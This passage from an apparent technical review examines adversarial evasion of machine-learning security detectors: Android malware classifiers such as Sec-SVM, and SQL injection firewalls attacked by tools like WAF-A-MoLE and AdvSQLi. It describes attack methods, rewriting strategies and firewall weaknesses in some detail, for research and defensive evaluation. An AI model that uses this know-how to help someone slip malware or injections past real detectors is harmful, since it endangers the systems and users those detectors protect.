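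This experiment shows the effect of a cap on the weights, but not the effect of ordinary regularisation, because C was the same for every detector. A stronger penalty on ‖w‖ might also have helped the ordinary SVM. The improvement came from a penalty that matched the attack. A later section covers a similar penalty on the rules of a web application firewall.

The cap also changed the attacker's best strategy. Against the ordinary SVM, the attack mostly added features, most often a call to a function that reads the text of messages, which only 2.4% of malware already contained. In Sec-SVM, the limit ended up looser for weights that indicate malware than for weights that indicate a benign app, so the attacker gained more by removing features than by adding them. Removing a feature from a real app is harder than adding one, because the rest of the program may depend on the deleted call.

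Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM may still perform unsatisfactorily against an attacker who knows the weights or trains a surrogate model (a later section covers surrogate attacks on Drebin). They also found that after many changes, the features of malware could become almost identical to those of benign apps. Only a different feature set would help at that point.

They doubted that attackers could go that far. They argued that changing many features of a real app without breaking it may be very difficult, so a detector that requires more changes to evade should be safer in practice. However, their guided attacks only altered lists of features and didn't produce any apps.

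### Evenness as a warning sign

If spreading the evidence makes a detector harder to evade, a defender might be able to recognise a robust detector without simulating any attacks. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested this idea. In a linear detector, feature i contributes rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ to an app's score, which is its weight if the feature is present and zero if it is absent. One of their two measures of how evenly a decision draws on the features is

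E = (1/m) · Σ|rᵢ| / max|rᵢ|

where m is the number of contributions under consideration. E is 1 if all the contributions are equally large and 1/m if only one of them counts.

Melis and colleagues trained five kinds of detector, including Sec-SVM, on the original Drebin apps from 2010 to 2012 and on about 130,000 newer apps from 2014 to 2016. They attacked the detectors only by adding features. Sec-SVM again caught slightly less unmodified malware than the others, and evading it took more than 20 added features on average.

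One example is an app from the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Each of the ten largest contributions made up about 3.4% to 3.5% of the total in Sec-SVM, compared with 3.5% to 10.4% in a nonlinear SVM. For an app from another family, Plankton, Sec-SVM was about twice as even as the nonlinear SVM according to E (0.53 against 0.26), but this added little protection. Evading Sec-SVM took 39 additions, compared with 31 for the nonlinear SVM.

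Across many apps, evenness and robustness tended to go together. With the other measure of evenness, the correlation on the older apps ranged from 0.47 for ridge regression, another linear method, to 0.80 for the nonlinear SVM. The correlation was less reliable on the newer apps, where it dropped to 0.18 for ridge regression. The plain gradient was not a useful guide to robustness. In a linear detector, it is the same for every app. For the nonlinear SVM on the newer apps, the correlation was −0.78, so more even gradients went with *less* robustness.

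Within a linear detector, the correlation between how evenly an app's features contribute to its score and how hard the app is to disguise may partly reflect its starting score, which the defender already knows. An attacker who only adds features can use nearly the same additions for every app, so an app is hard to disguise mainly because its score was high to begin with. Apps with many moderately suspicious features have both high scores and even contributions.

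### From feature lists to working apps

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that produces real apps, so it tests whether having to change more features makes evasion harder. They trained an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, with Sec-SVM's weights capped at about 0.25, on Drebin's features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious.

Here the cap greatly reduced detection even without an attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM only 4,108 (69%). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to difficulties in training their version of Sec-SVM. They also left both thresholds at zero instead of matching the false-alarm rates, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

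The attacker knows the detector's weights and may only add code. The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into the malicious one. The copied code never runs, so it doesn't interfere with what the malware does. The attack disguises this well enough that routine removal of dead code leaves the copied pieces in place. No piece may add more than one new permission, or any permission that Android classifies as dangerous. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the modified apps on a simulated phone as a basic check that they still worked, but didn't test everything the apps could do.

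A piece of real code rarely has only one feature. Code that calls a function also needs the values to pass to it, the classes that compute those values, and whatever those classes call. The attack copies all of this together, and many of the parts are also features. Some of these side-effect features make the app look more benign, and others more malicious. The attacker can't choose them one by one, but can choose between whole pieces of code.

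Pierazzi and colleagues inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it added. They discarded pieces that looked malicious overall and kept the rest. For each malicious app, the attack ranks the pieces by how much they would lower its score, counting only features that the app doesn't already have. It then selects pieces from the top of the list until their combined effect is enough to make the detector classify the app as benign.

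In the earlier example, an app scores 5 above the threshold in a detector with a weight cap of 0.5, so an attacker who changes features one at a time needs at least 10 changes. But if one piece of code adds 12 features that count as benign and 2 that count as malicious, all with weights at the cap, its net effect is (12 − 2) × 0.5 = 5, and a single insertion is enough. The cap limits the effect of each feature, but the attacker's work depends on the number of insertions.

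Every app that the tool managed to produce evaded its detector, whether the ordinary SVM or Sec-SVM, even when Pierazzi and colleagues aimed for a score well inside the benign range instead of just below the threshold. Evading Sec-SVM took more features, over 50 on average. But the modified apps' general statistics differed little between the two detectors, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

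The 100% success rate excludes the apps that the tool failed to produce. When the aim was just to get below the threshold, it failed for 10.5% of apps against the ordinary SVM and 19.6% against Sec-SVM. With the more ambitious target, the failure rates were 15% and 26.7%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in the program-analysis software they used, which a determined attacker could presumably fix. Still, failures were more common against Sec-SVM, perhaps because larger insertions give the software more chances to go wrong.

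With the easier target, about 91% of all the malicious test apps get past the ordinary SVM and about 86% get past Sec-SVM, if we count every failed attack as a success for the defender and include the malware that each detector missed from the start. This is a small benefit, and Sec-SVM also missed many more unmodified malicious apps than the ordinary SVM did.

The two experiments are compatible. Sec-SVM does force an attacker to change more features, as Demontis and colleagues found. But the number of changed features turned out to be a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because working code changes many of them at once. So a penalty can match an attack mathematically and still fail to protect a detector if the attacker's effort is measured in the wrong way.

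Other attacks on working apps have since included Sec-SVM among their targets. *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (Berger, Dvir and Hajaj, 2022), a survey of research from 2012 to 2022, lists two. The first, from 2021, altered only the manifest and reduced detection by 100%. Its creators also ran commands in the modified apps to check that they still worked, which is a stricter test than installing and starting them. The second, EvadeDroid (2022), inserted code without access to the detector's weights and reduced detection by 81%. The survey gives one figure for each attack, although both had several targets, so the reduction for Sec-SVM alone may differ.

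## Guided and random rewriting of SQL injections

An SQL injection is much easier to rewrite than an Android app, since the attacker only has to edit a line of text. In the WAF-A-MoLE study, Demetrio and colleagues attacked nine detectors with the same kinds of rewriting, applied either at random or guided by the detector's score. The guided search evaded all nine, but random rewriting failed against four, all versions of a detector called SQLiGoT. Demetrio and colleagues attribute SQLiGoT's resistance partly to regularisation, although they had no unregularised detector to compare it with.

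### The search

WAF-A-MoLE can rewrite a query in seven ways. It can change the capitals in keywords, swap one kind of white space for another, insert comments, alter the text of comments, write numbers in a different notation, replace an operator with an equivalent one, and add conditions that make no difference to the outcome. The attacker needs to see the detector's score but doesn't need its weights or features. The search goes as follows:

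1. Score the original query and put it in a pool.
2. Take the lowest-scoring query in the pool and make several random rewrites of it.
3. Score the rewrites, and add to the pool those that score lower than the query they came from.
4. Stop if a query scores at or below the detector's threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The search rewrites queries at random and is guided only in choosing which rewrites to keep and build on. Earlier queries stay in the pool, so the search can return to one of them when a line of rewrites stops improving. It can still get stuck, because it never accepts a version that scores worse than its predecessor, even if one more rewrite would produce a much better one. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found that it didn't stop the search from succeeding.

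In a companion article on the tool, Demetrio and colleagues give an example with a toy detector that blocks anything scoring above 0.5. The score is three times the share of characters that are quotation marks, equals signs or spaces, capped at 1. A 14-character injection with four such characters scores 3 × 4/14, or about 0.86. Six rewrites of it score between 0.63 and 0.79. The lowest score, 3 × 4/19, comes from adding five characters to a comment. The next round starts from this version, and adding another five characters would lower the score to 3 × 4/24 = 0.5, which passes.

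### The nine detectors

The first detector, WAF-Brain, is a recurrent neural network, which processes text in order. It predicts each character of a query from the five before it and bases its score on how accurate those predictions are.

Four other detectors count tokens, which are units of SQL such as keywords, comparison operators and values. Each passes the counts to a different model: naive Bayes (which treats each count as independent evidence), a random forest of 25 decision trees, a linear SVM, and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel (which allows a curved boundary).

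SQLiGoT, which Kar and colleagues developed in 2016, also uses an SVM, but its features describe a graph. Each token is a node, and links join tokens that occur near each other. The graph has four versions because it can be directed, with links that show which token came first, or undirected, and its links can have equal weights or weights that depend on the distance between the tokens.

Demetrio and colleagues found no public collection of harmless SQL queries, so they generated their own from a grammar and filled in names, countries and similar values. The malicious values came from two standard security-testing tools. They trained the token-based detectors and SQLiGoT on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious queries, then benchmarked them on 8,000 of each.

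The table shows each SVM's C value (a smaller C means stronger regularisation), its cross-validation accuracy and its accuracy on the benchmark. Cross-validation tests a model on parts of the training data held back in turn. The last column, taken from the companion article, gives the number of rounds the guided search needed.

| Detector | C | Cross-validation | Benchmark | Guided rounds to evade |
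|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain | – | – | 98.27% | 7 |
| Tokens, naive Bayes | – | 54.2% | 50.16% | 46 |
| Tokens, random forest | – | 87.3% | 98.33% | 2 |
| Tokens, linear SVM | 19.30 | 80.5% | 98.75% | 24 |
| Tokens, Gaussian SVM | 278.25 | 93.1% | 97.82% | 3 |
| SQLiGoT, directed, distance weights | 4.64 | 99.85% | 90.61% | – |
| SQLiGoT, directed, equal weights | 2.15 | 99.74% | 90.52% | – |
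| SQLiGoT, undirected, distance weights | 2.15 | 99.10% | 96.38% | 134 |
| SQLiGoT, undirected, equal weights | 2.15 | 98.89% | 96.25% | 290 |

The ranking of the detectors nearly reverses between the two accuracy columns. The linear SVM goes from 80.5% to 98.75%, while the directed versions of SQLiGoT drop from almost 100% to about 90%. Duplicates may partly explain this. Many of the generated queries have identical features, and after merging them Demetrio and colleagues had only 768 harmless and 7,963 malicious examples for the token-based detectors. A common pattern may count hundreds of times in the benchmark, so whether a detector classifies it correctly can greatly affect its accuracy.

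Some of the benchmark figures are also inconsistent. The linear SVM reportedly caught 98.76% of the attacks with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. With equal numbers of harmless and malicious queries, its accuracy would be about 99.4%, not the reported 98.75%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a percentage point.

### One guided run against a hundred random ones

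Every attack started from the same short textbook injection, which all nine detectors flagged with full confidence. Demetrio and colleagues ran the guided search once on each detector and the random attack 100 times, using the same seven kinds of rewriting for both. At each point, they compared the guided search with the best of the 100 random runs. This gives the random attack a large advantage in runs but a smaller one in tries, because each guided round scores several rewrites.

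WAF-Brain's confidence fell quickly as the query was rewritten. Demetrio and colleagues think this is because the query grew far too long for the detector's five-character windows. The token-based detectors also did badly, because harmless and malicious queries often have similar token counts. The random attack had a negligible chance of success against SQLiGoT. The guided search still evaded it, but needed more effort.

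The rounds in the table show how much more. They are lower limits because Demetrio and colleagues ran the search several times on each detector and reported the fastest run in the companion article. They also can't be compared with counts of queries sent to the detector, which would be several times higher.

Accuracy did not predict robustness. The linear SVM had the highest benchmark accuracy and lasted 24 rounds, while the random forest, with 98.33%, lasted two. The version of SQLiGoT that lasted 290 rounds was only 96.25% accurate.

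The detectors also had very different false-alarm rates, which makes them harder to compare. The published precision and detection figures imply that the directed versions of SQLiGoT flagged about 16% of harmless queries and the undirected versions about 4.5%, while the linear SVM flagged at most about 1%. Some of SQLiGoT's resistance may therefore come from a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold can't explain all of the resistance, because naive Bayes flagged about 98% of harmless queries and the search still evaded it in 46 rounds.

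### Whether regularisation made the difference

Demetrio and colleagues describe the starting query as sitting on a plateau, a region where SQLiGoT's score stays high under almost any single rewrite. They give three reasons. First, SQLiGoT distinguishes many more tokens than the other detectors, so a harmless and a malicious query are less likely to end up with the same features. Second, its features are redundant because neighbouring ones describe the same token, so a rewrite that disturbs one presumably leaves other evidence in place. Third, regularisation has a smoothing effect.

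Any one of these three could have produced the result alone. If the square-root-of-d result carries over to rewriting, richer features would widen the gap between random and guided attacks even without regularisation, because they increase d.

Of the three properties, regularisation is also the only one that SQLiGoT shared with the detectors that failed. Demetrio and colleagues state that they properly regularised all the models they trained, which include the token-based SVMs. WAF-Brain has a dropout layer, which is another form of regularisation. So regularisation was not enough to withstand even the random attack.

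SQLiGoT may still have had more regularisation than the others, since its C values are between 2.15 and 4.64, against 19.30 and 278.25 for the two token-based SVMs. But the effect of C depends on the scale of the features and the number of examples, so these values are not comparable between detectors with different features. The token-based SVMs share their features, and the one with the larger C was evaded much sooner. However, one has a straight boundary and the other a curved one, so the difference may not be due to C.

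A Gaussian SVM also has a second setting that affects smoothness, γ, which determines how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. A smaller γ gives a smoother score. It was 0.013 for the token-based detector and between 0.26 and 0.71 for SQLiGoT, so by this measure SQLiGoT was the *less* smooth of the two. (The caution about scale applies to γ as well.)

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the directed and undirected versions of SQLiGoT with equal link weights, which have the same C (2.15) and γ (0.26). The undirected version was the most resilient of the four, and the regularisation setting can't explain its advantage over the directed one. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that its features depend less on the exact order of the tokens, so rewriting disturbs them less.

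They didn't attack versions of SQLiGoT that differed only in C, so the experiment doesn't test their claim about regularisation, which they base on work by Demontis and colleagues. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis for SQLiGoT, but even if it is right, regularisation only delayed the guided search.

### Whether the rewritten queries still worked

Demetrio and colleagues chose rewrites that should preserve what a query does, but they don't describe testing the rewritten queries on a database. Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *AdvSQLi*. They built six small websites with SQL injection flaws, used WAF-A-MoLE to turn 100 working injections into about 10,000 rewritten ones, and compared their results with those of the originals. After four rounds of rewriting, half the injections no longer worked.

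The fault occurs because WAF-A-MoLE finds the parts to replace by matching strings of characters, without analysing the query's grammar. It can therefore replace the first two letters of the keyword ORDER as if they were the operator OR, which breaks the query.

This casts some doubt on the evasions of SQLiGoT, which took well over 100 rounds. A query that no longer works is useless to an attacker, however low its score. The damage may have been rarer in those experiments, though, because the starting injection was very simple and contained few words that the tool could misread.

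Qu and colleagues also rejected the WAF-A-MoLE data for their own experiments. The dataset labels complete SQL statements as harmless or malicious, whereas a web application firewall inspects only the text a visitor sends, before the website assembles the complete statement.

### A stronger search and a fairer random baseline

Qu and colleagues' attack, AdvSQLi, first breaks an injection down into a tree of grammatical parts, then uses a set of grammar rules to generate equivalents for each part. All of the injections they rewrote this way still worked on their six websites, although they don't claim that every possible injection would.

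To choose among the rewrites, AdvSQLi uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each branch of the search tree is a sequence of rewrites. The search repeatedly picks the branch with the highest value of

Q/N + c·√(2 ln M / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried the branch, Q is the total of the results so far, M is the number of visits to the parent branch, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. The search then adds a rewrite to the chosen branch, completes the sequence at random, and credits the result to every branch along the way. By default it applies at most ten rewrites, with ten trials before each choice, so it sends the detector about 100 queries per injection.

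For comparison, Qu and colleagues also combined the same rewrites at random, with up to 10,000 tries per injection. This comparison tests guidance better than the WAF-A-MoLE study did, because it uses 1,000 test injections from each of two public datasets instead of a single starting query and sets the thresholds to fixed false-alarm rates. The detectors were a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The next table shows the share of injections that evaded each detector with the threshold at 1% false alarms.

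| Detector and dataset | Random, up to 10,000 tries | WAF-A-MoLE | AdvSQLi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, HttpParams | 7.9% | 9.3% | 26.5% |
| LSTM, HttpParams | 9.3% | 10.2% | 23.6% |
| CNN, Kaggle | 12.5% | 25.2% | 36.0% |
| LSTM, Kaggle | 20.6% | 36.5% | 78.8% |

AdvSQLi succeeded 2.5 to 4 times as often as random rewriting, with about a hundredth of the tries. In most cases it exceeded the random attack's final success rate within a few dozen queries.

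Accuracy again did not predict robustness. On the Kaggle data, the CNN and the LSTM classified 99.45% and 99.50% of unmodified inputs correctly, but AdvSQLi evaded the LSTM more than twice as often as the CNN. When Qu and colleagues changed the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, AdvSQLi's success rate against the LSTM rose from 78.8% to 91.4%.

WAF-Brain was too weak for the comparison to be very informative. At a 1% false alarm rate, even random rewriting evaded it almost every time. Qu and colleagues lowered its threshold to make it stricter, but random rewriting still succeeded on more than 97% of injections. WAF-A-MoLE, which is guided, succeeded on only about 76% in that test, so a guided attack can do worse than a random one if it has poorer rewrites and far fewer tries.

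They also tried two defences on the CNN. Cleaning up each query before scoring it, such as by removing comments and standardising capitals, reduced AdvSQLi's success rate only from 26.5% to 25.2%. Adding 1,341 successful random rewrites to the training data reduced it to 18.4%. The retraining also reduced accuracy on unmodified inputs from 99.9% to 96.1%. If the retrained network made more false alarms, that alone would have made it harder to evade.

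### Firewalls that answer only yes or no

A commercial firewall's response normally shows only whether a request was blocked. WAF-A-MoLE can't use this to guide its search, because all blocked queries score the same. AdvSQLi can search with only this information, and Qu and colleagues used it on seven firewalls, including those of Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and F5. They again compared it with random rewriting.

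Guidance helped much less here. When injections from the HttpParams data were sent in the ordinary way through a web address, AdvSQLi got 82% of those initially blocked past F5's rules, while random rewriting got 71% past. Against Cloudflare, the figures were 21% and 20%. The largest relative difference was against ModSecurity, an open-source firewall with hand-written rules, where AdvSQLi succeeded with 11.6% and random rewriting with 5.7%.

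One likely reason is that a yes-or-no answer gives a search less information than a score does. Another is that some of the rules were easy to bypass by accident. For several of the firewalls, inserting comments was sometimes enough, and a random attack will find such a weakness almost as quickly as a guided one.

AdvSQLi needed about 10 queries on average to get an injection past ModSecurity, while a random variant of WAF-A-MoLE needed between 19 and 33. These averages cover only injections on which both attacks succeeded, so they leave out the harder cases.

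Some of the highest success rates came from several firewalls' poor handling of JSON, a common format for structured data, rather than from the decision boundary. AdvSQLi got up to 99.7% of injections past Amazon's firewall when the request used JSON. F5, Cloudflare and Wallarm changed their products after Qu and colleagues reported the flaws, and the other vendors were still working on theirs when the study appeared, so the figures describe older versions.

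### An attack that learns which rewrites to use

*SSQLi* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. At each step, the program picks one of 14 rewriting strategies based on the kind of injection and the rewrites it has already applied. It gets a reward when the result evades the detector, and it may take up to 100 steps per injection.

The targets were eight learned detectors and two firewalls, SafeDog and ModSecurity. Nine of the ten detected over 99% of unmodified injections. Under attack, an SVM and an LSTM detected less than 5%, and the highest evasion rate for any detector was 97.39%. An ensemble whose models vote on each query did best, detecting about 60%. The study attributes this to the voting, but it didn't vary the number of models or any other property of the ensemble separately.

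The limit of 100 steps leaves out the queries needed to train the program. During training, the program sends every rewritten injection to the detector, over 50 passes through the training injections. A website's operator might notice that many blocked requests, but an attacker with a copy of the detector would avoid this by training against the copy.

The SSQLi study had no random baseline. It compared SSQLi with WAF-A-MoLE and with a different learning algorithm that used the same 14 strategies, and SSQLi did better than both. WAF-A-MoLE only slightly affected these detectors, even with 100 rounds, although it had evaded all nine of its original targets. A defender who had tested the SVM or the LSTM with WAF-A-MoLE alone would have thought the detector was robust.

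Two later tools follow the same approach. *XploitSQL* (2024) combines a language model with reinforcement learning and reduced detection by every detector in its tests. *WAFUzz* (2025), like AdvSQLi, uses grammar rules and Monte Carlo tree search, and it reports better results than WAF-A-MoLE.

It is fairly clear from these studies that a guided search can defeat many SQL injection detectors that do well on ordinary data, and that it is usually more efficient than random rewriting when it has access to the detector's score. None of the studies trained the same detector with different amounts of regularisation, so they did not test the explanation that Demetrio and colleagues gave for SQLiGoT's resistance.

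### How a recent detector was tested

In *Detection and Mitigation of SQL Injection-based Attacks in Web Security*, Shetty, Kothari and colleagues (2026) presented a detector that they describe as resistant to evasion. It averages the outputs of a random forest, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Its 20 features include the length of the query, the number of comments and how random the characters look. The combined detector was about 98% accurate on test data.

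The test data contained 6,000 queries, of which 600 were injections with known tricks for getting past firewalls. Shetty and colleagues took these from public lists and a testing tool. They also generated variants from templates that change capitals, spacing, comments and encoding, much as WAF-A-MoLE does. They chose all of these without regard to the detector's response, and drew the training and test queries from the same collection. The result shows that the detector recognises familiar tricks in new queries. They describe no guided search, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who keeps the changes that lower its score.

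The detector's output would be very useful to such an attacker. For each query, the software reports a confidence score and the five features that contributed most to the decision. Shetty and colleagues intend this information for security staff, and access would have to be limited to them, because WAF-A-MoLE needs only the score.

We can't tell from one detector how common this kind of testing is. Shetty and colleagues cite Pasini and others, who tested detectors on adversarial injections and then retrained them on such examples. Floris and colleagues, whose firewall uses ModSecurity's rules as features, went further by using WAF-A-MoLE for both training and testing.

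## Robust penalties and adversarial training in a SQL injection firewall

ModSec-AdvLearn, a firewall that Floris and colleagues presented in its final form in June 2025, gives a better test of regularisation than the SQL injection studies so far. They trained detectors with different penalties on the same features, attacked them all with the same tool and compared them at the same false-alarm rate. A penalty designed for the attack gave almost full protection on one dataset and none on the other. Training on rewritten attacks was more dependable, but they tested it only with the tool that had produced those attacks.

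### Firewall rules as features

The open-source firewall ModSecurity normally runs with the Core Rule Set, a public collection of hand-written rules. Floris and colleagues used a version with 319 rules, 62 of which target SQL injection. Each rule has a severity from 2 to 5 and matches a text pattern, such as typical SQL comments. ModSecurity adds up the severities of the rules a request matches and blocks the request if the total passes a threshold.

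Operators choose one of four nested rule sets. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same group, lists 20 rules in the smallest set and adds 31, 7 and 2 in the larger ones, for a total of 60 rather than 62. A larger set should catch more attacks, but it also matches more legitimate requests. With the hand-assigned severities, the extra rules could lower detection at a given false-alarm rate. On one of the two datasets in the 2025 study, ModSecurity caught 92.80% of attacks with the smallest set and only 75.71% with the largest, both at a 1% false-alarm rate.

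ModSec-AdvLearn treats each of the 62 rules as a yes-or-no feature and learns its weight from examples. If the detector is linear, an operator can put the learned weights back into ModSecurity in place of the severities. The severities are all positive, so an attacker can lower a request's score only by avoiding rules. Some learned weights may be negative, which can improve accuracy but also lets an attacker lower the score by triggering the rules with those weights.

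Learning can't help a detector catch an attack that matches no rules. On the dataset just mentioned, every learned detector also caught exactly 92.80% of attacks with the smallest rule set, probably because the remaining attacks matched none of the set's 20 rules.

The ordinary detectors used either L2, the standard SVM's penalty on squared weights, or L1, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that sets many weights to exactly zero. On the other dataset, the L2 SVM used 50 rules and the L1 SVM used 37.

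### The penalty and the worst case

Floris and colleagues also wanted a penalty for attackers who affect only a few rules. They allow the attacker up to λ switches per query, each of which turns one rule on or off. They state that training against the worst choice of switches is equivalent to this problem:

minimise over w and b: Σ ℓ(yᵢ, g(xᵢ)) + λ·max|wⱼ|

The last term is an L∞ penalty, which charges only for the largest weight. They cite Xu and colleagues for the equivalence.

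But the two problems differ, because the theorem covers only a budget shared across the whole training set. With 20,000 training queries and λ = 3, the formula prepares the detector for three switches in total, not three in every query. If each query has its own budget, the penalty has to go inside that query's loss.

Even that version overstates the attacker's power, because it assumes that every switch can lower the score by the heaviest rule's weight, but each yes-or-no feature can change only once. If the three heaviest rules have weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, three switches can lower the score by at most 1.4, while the penalty allows for 3.

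The error turns out to matter less than one might expect, because the detector that they actually trained has a cap on its weights instead of a penalty:

minimise over w and b: Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)), with every wⱼ between −t and t

They call it SecSVM, after the Android detector, although it has a single cap for all features and no L2 penalty. With the right cap, it does solve the problem with separate budgets. To see this, take the solution of that problem and let s be its largest weight. Each query incurs a loss if it scores below 1 + λs on the correct side. Now divide all the weights and b by 1 + λs. The detector's decisions stay the same, the loss starts at a score of 1 again, and the largest weight is

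t = s / (1 + λs)

So the rescaled weights solve the capped problem for this value of t.

This t is always smaller than 1/λ, so guarding against three switches per query requires a cap below 1/3. Floris and colleagues usually chose a cap of 0.5, which corresponds to a budget of fewer than two switches. They picked it for its results on unmodified queries, so there was no particular reason for it to suit the attack.

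### Detection under attack

The first of the two datasets is the generated data from the WAF-A-MoLE study. The second combines harmless real web requests with attacks from public collections and from a testing tool run with scripts that disguise its output.

Floris and colleagues used WAF-A-MoLE, the guided search tool from the previous section, to rewrite 2,000 test attacks from each dataset, with up to 2,000 queries to the detector per attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at a 1% false alarm rate with all the rules switched on. In each cell, the first figure is for the original attacks and the second is for the rewritten ones.

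| Detector | Generated queries | Same, after adversarial training | Web traffic | Same, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity's own severities | 61.00 → 39.12 | – | 75.71 → 30.85 | – |
| SVM, L1 penalty | 86.80 → 63.97 | 85.30 → 82.55 | 99.41 → 69.86 | 99.26 → 93.46 |
| SVM, L2 penalty | 86.80 → 62.95 | 85.25 → 81.40 | 99.41 → 70.66 | 99.26 → 92.86 |
| SecSVM | 82.58 → 58.68 | 84.15 → 81.84 | 99.50 → 98.26 | 99.65 → 98.41 |
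| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 85.95 → 58.37 | 84.05 → 80.15 | 99.46 → 87.61 | 99.61 → 94.29 |
| Random forest | 87.00 → 64.30 | 87.22 → 84.90 | 99.56 → 87.45 | 99.65 → 95.07 |

Before adversarial training, the ordinary penalties left the SVMs badly exposed. On web traffic, the L2 version caught 99.41% of the original attacks and 70.66% of the rewritten ones. The L1 version did about equally well under attack, although it spread its decisions over fewer rules. (With 2,000 attacks, a difference of a point or so could easily be chance.)

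SecSVM lost only 1.24 points on web traffic. On the generated queries, it lost 23.9 points, the same as the ordinary SVM, and it had started from a lower detection rate.

Robustness depends on more than the penalty. The logistic regression has the same features and L2 penalty as one of the SVMs and differs mainly in its loss function. On web traffic, it detected 17 percentage points more of the rewritten attacks than that SVM did, although the two were practically tied on the originals. One possible reason is that the SVM's loss is zero for any example that scores at least 1 on the correct side, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling beyond that point. But on the generated queries, the logistic regression did slightly worse than the SVM.

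### Why the cap helped on one dataset and not the other

SecSVM did not fail with every rule set on the generated queries. It protected well with the two smaller ones:

| Rule set | SVM, L2 penalty | SecSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 69.50 → 39.20 | 63.70 → 57.65 |
| Second | 83.10 → 59.90 | 80.78 → 76.71 |
| Third | 86.80 → 62.71 | 82.75 → 61.96 |
| All rules | 86.80 → 62.95 | 82.58 → 58.68 |

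The third set adds only about seven rules, which raised SecSVM's detection of the original attacks by 2 points but lowered its detection of the rewritten ones by almost 15. Floris and colleagues suggest that the larger sets contain rules that were important in training but that the attack can avoid.

They also examined which rules the attack affects, using the L1 SVM on the generated queries. More than a third of the rules matched the rewritten attacks less often than the originals, and most of the detector's positive weight was on these rules. A second group was unaffected. A third matched only after rewriting, because the changes that remove one suspicious pattern can introduce another.

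A cap ignores these groups and limits the weight of every rule equally, whether or not an attacker can avoid it. SecSVM gave some weight to 61 of the 62 rules. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an injection matches eight rules with a weight of 0.5 each, so it scores 4. If rewriting the injection can stop three of those rules from matching, it still scores 2.5 and the firewall blocks it. If rewriting can stop five, it scores 1.5 and gets through under the same cap. As in the Android attack, a single edit may also change several features at once.

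Attacks in the web traffic probably score further above the detection threshold than those in the generated data. Ordinary web requests rarely resemble SQL, while the harmless examples in the generated data are SQL statements and may match many of the same rules as attacks. Keeping false alarms at 1% on the generated data therefore requires a high threshold, which leaves attacks a smaller margin above it. SecSVM detects 99.50% of unmodified attacks on web traffic and 82.58% on the generated queries, which fits this explanation. Spreading the weights helps if enough rules still match after an attack is rewritten. The disguised attacks in the web-traffic training data may also have helped, but every detector trained on them, so they don't explain SecSVM's lead over the ordinary SVM.

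This is conjecture, because the analysis of individual rules covered neither SecSVM nor the web traffic. The 98.26% could also partly reflect a weakness in the search. When many rules have the same capped weight, a rewrite that switches one off and another on leaves the score unchanged, so WAF-A-MoLE discards it, even if it would have been a useful step.

### Training on rewritten attacks

For adversarial training, Floris and colleagues ran WAF-A-MoLE against each trained detector, then retrained the detector with the rewritten attacks. These made up half of the training attacks in the generated data and a quarter in the web traffic. They attacked and retrained each detector only once, while the textbook method repeats both steps.

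They then generated new attacks against the retrained detectors. This is an important strength of the experiment, because attacks made against the old detectors would have been much easier to catch. On the generated queries, the L2 SVM lost 3.85 points under attack, compared with 23.85 before retraining, and SecSVM lost 2.3. Retraining reduced ordinary detection by at most 2.5 points for any detector, and improved it for SecSVM.

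After adversarial training, the choice of penalty made little difference on the generated queries, where all three SVMs detected between 81% and 83% of the rewritten attacks. SecSVM kept its lead on web traffic, but almost none of that lead came from the retraining. The retrained SecSVM worked best with a weight cap of 1.0, twice the usual value, so a weaker restriction on the weights worked better once the training data contained real rewritten queries.

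Retraining moved the L1 SVM's weight away from rules that WAF-A-MoLE could avoid, towards rules that it couldn't avoid and rules that it triggered by accident. This helps against WAF-A-MoLE, but the extra weight on the accidentally triggered rules is useless against a tool that evades the firewall without inserting the same kinds of comments or conditions. The detector also gave negative weights to some of the avoidable rules, and Floris and colleagues note that this leaves the search a way to succeed.

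They report an improvement in robustness of up to 85%. This figure is relative. The retrained random forest detected 84.90% of the rewritten attacks on the generated queries, which is 1.85 times the 45.86% detected by ModSecurity's best rule set. The difference is 39 percentage points, and nearly half of it comes from learning the weights, since the random forest detected 64.30% before any adversarial training. Their claimed 30% improvement in ordinary detection is also relative, a rise from 66.82% to 87.00%.

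The experiment gives less evidence about the strength of regularisation than about its kind. Floris and colleagues chose both C and the cap for performance on unmodified training data, and C was usually 0.5. They don't report how detection under attack changes with C, so a stronger L2 penalty might have done better or worse. They also didn't include a random attack.

WAF-A-MoLE generated both the training and the test attacks, using the same seven kinds of rewriting and the same search, though the individual queries differed. The earlier finding that many of the tool's rewritten injections no longer work also applies here. Some of the evasions may therefore be useless to an attacker, and some of the retraining may have taught the detectors to recognise broken queries. Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks optimised against the retrained detectors still succeed, though less often.

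### A detector of malicious shell commands

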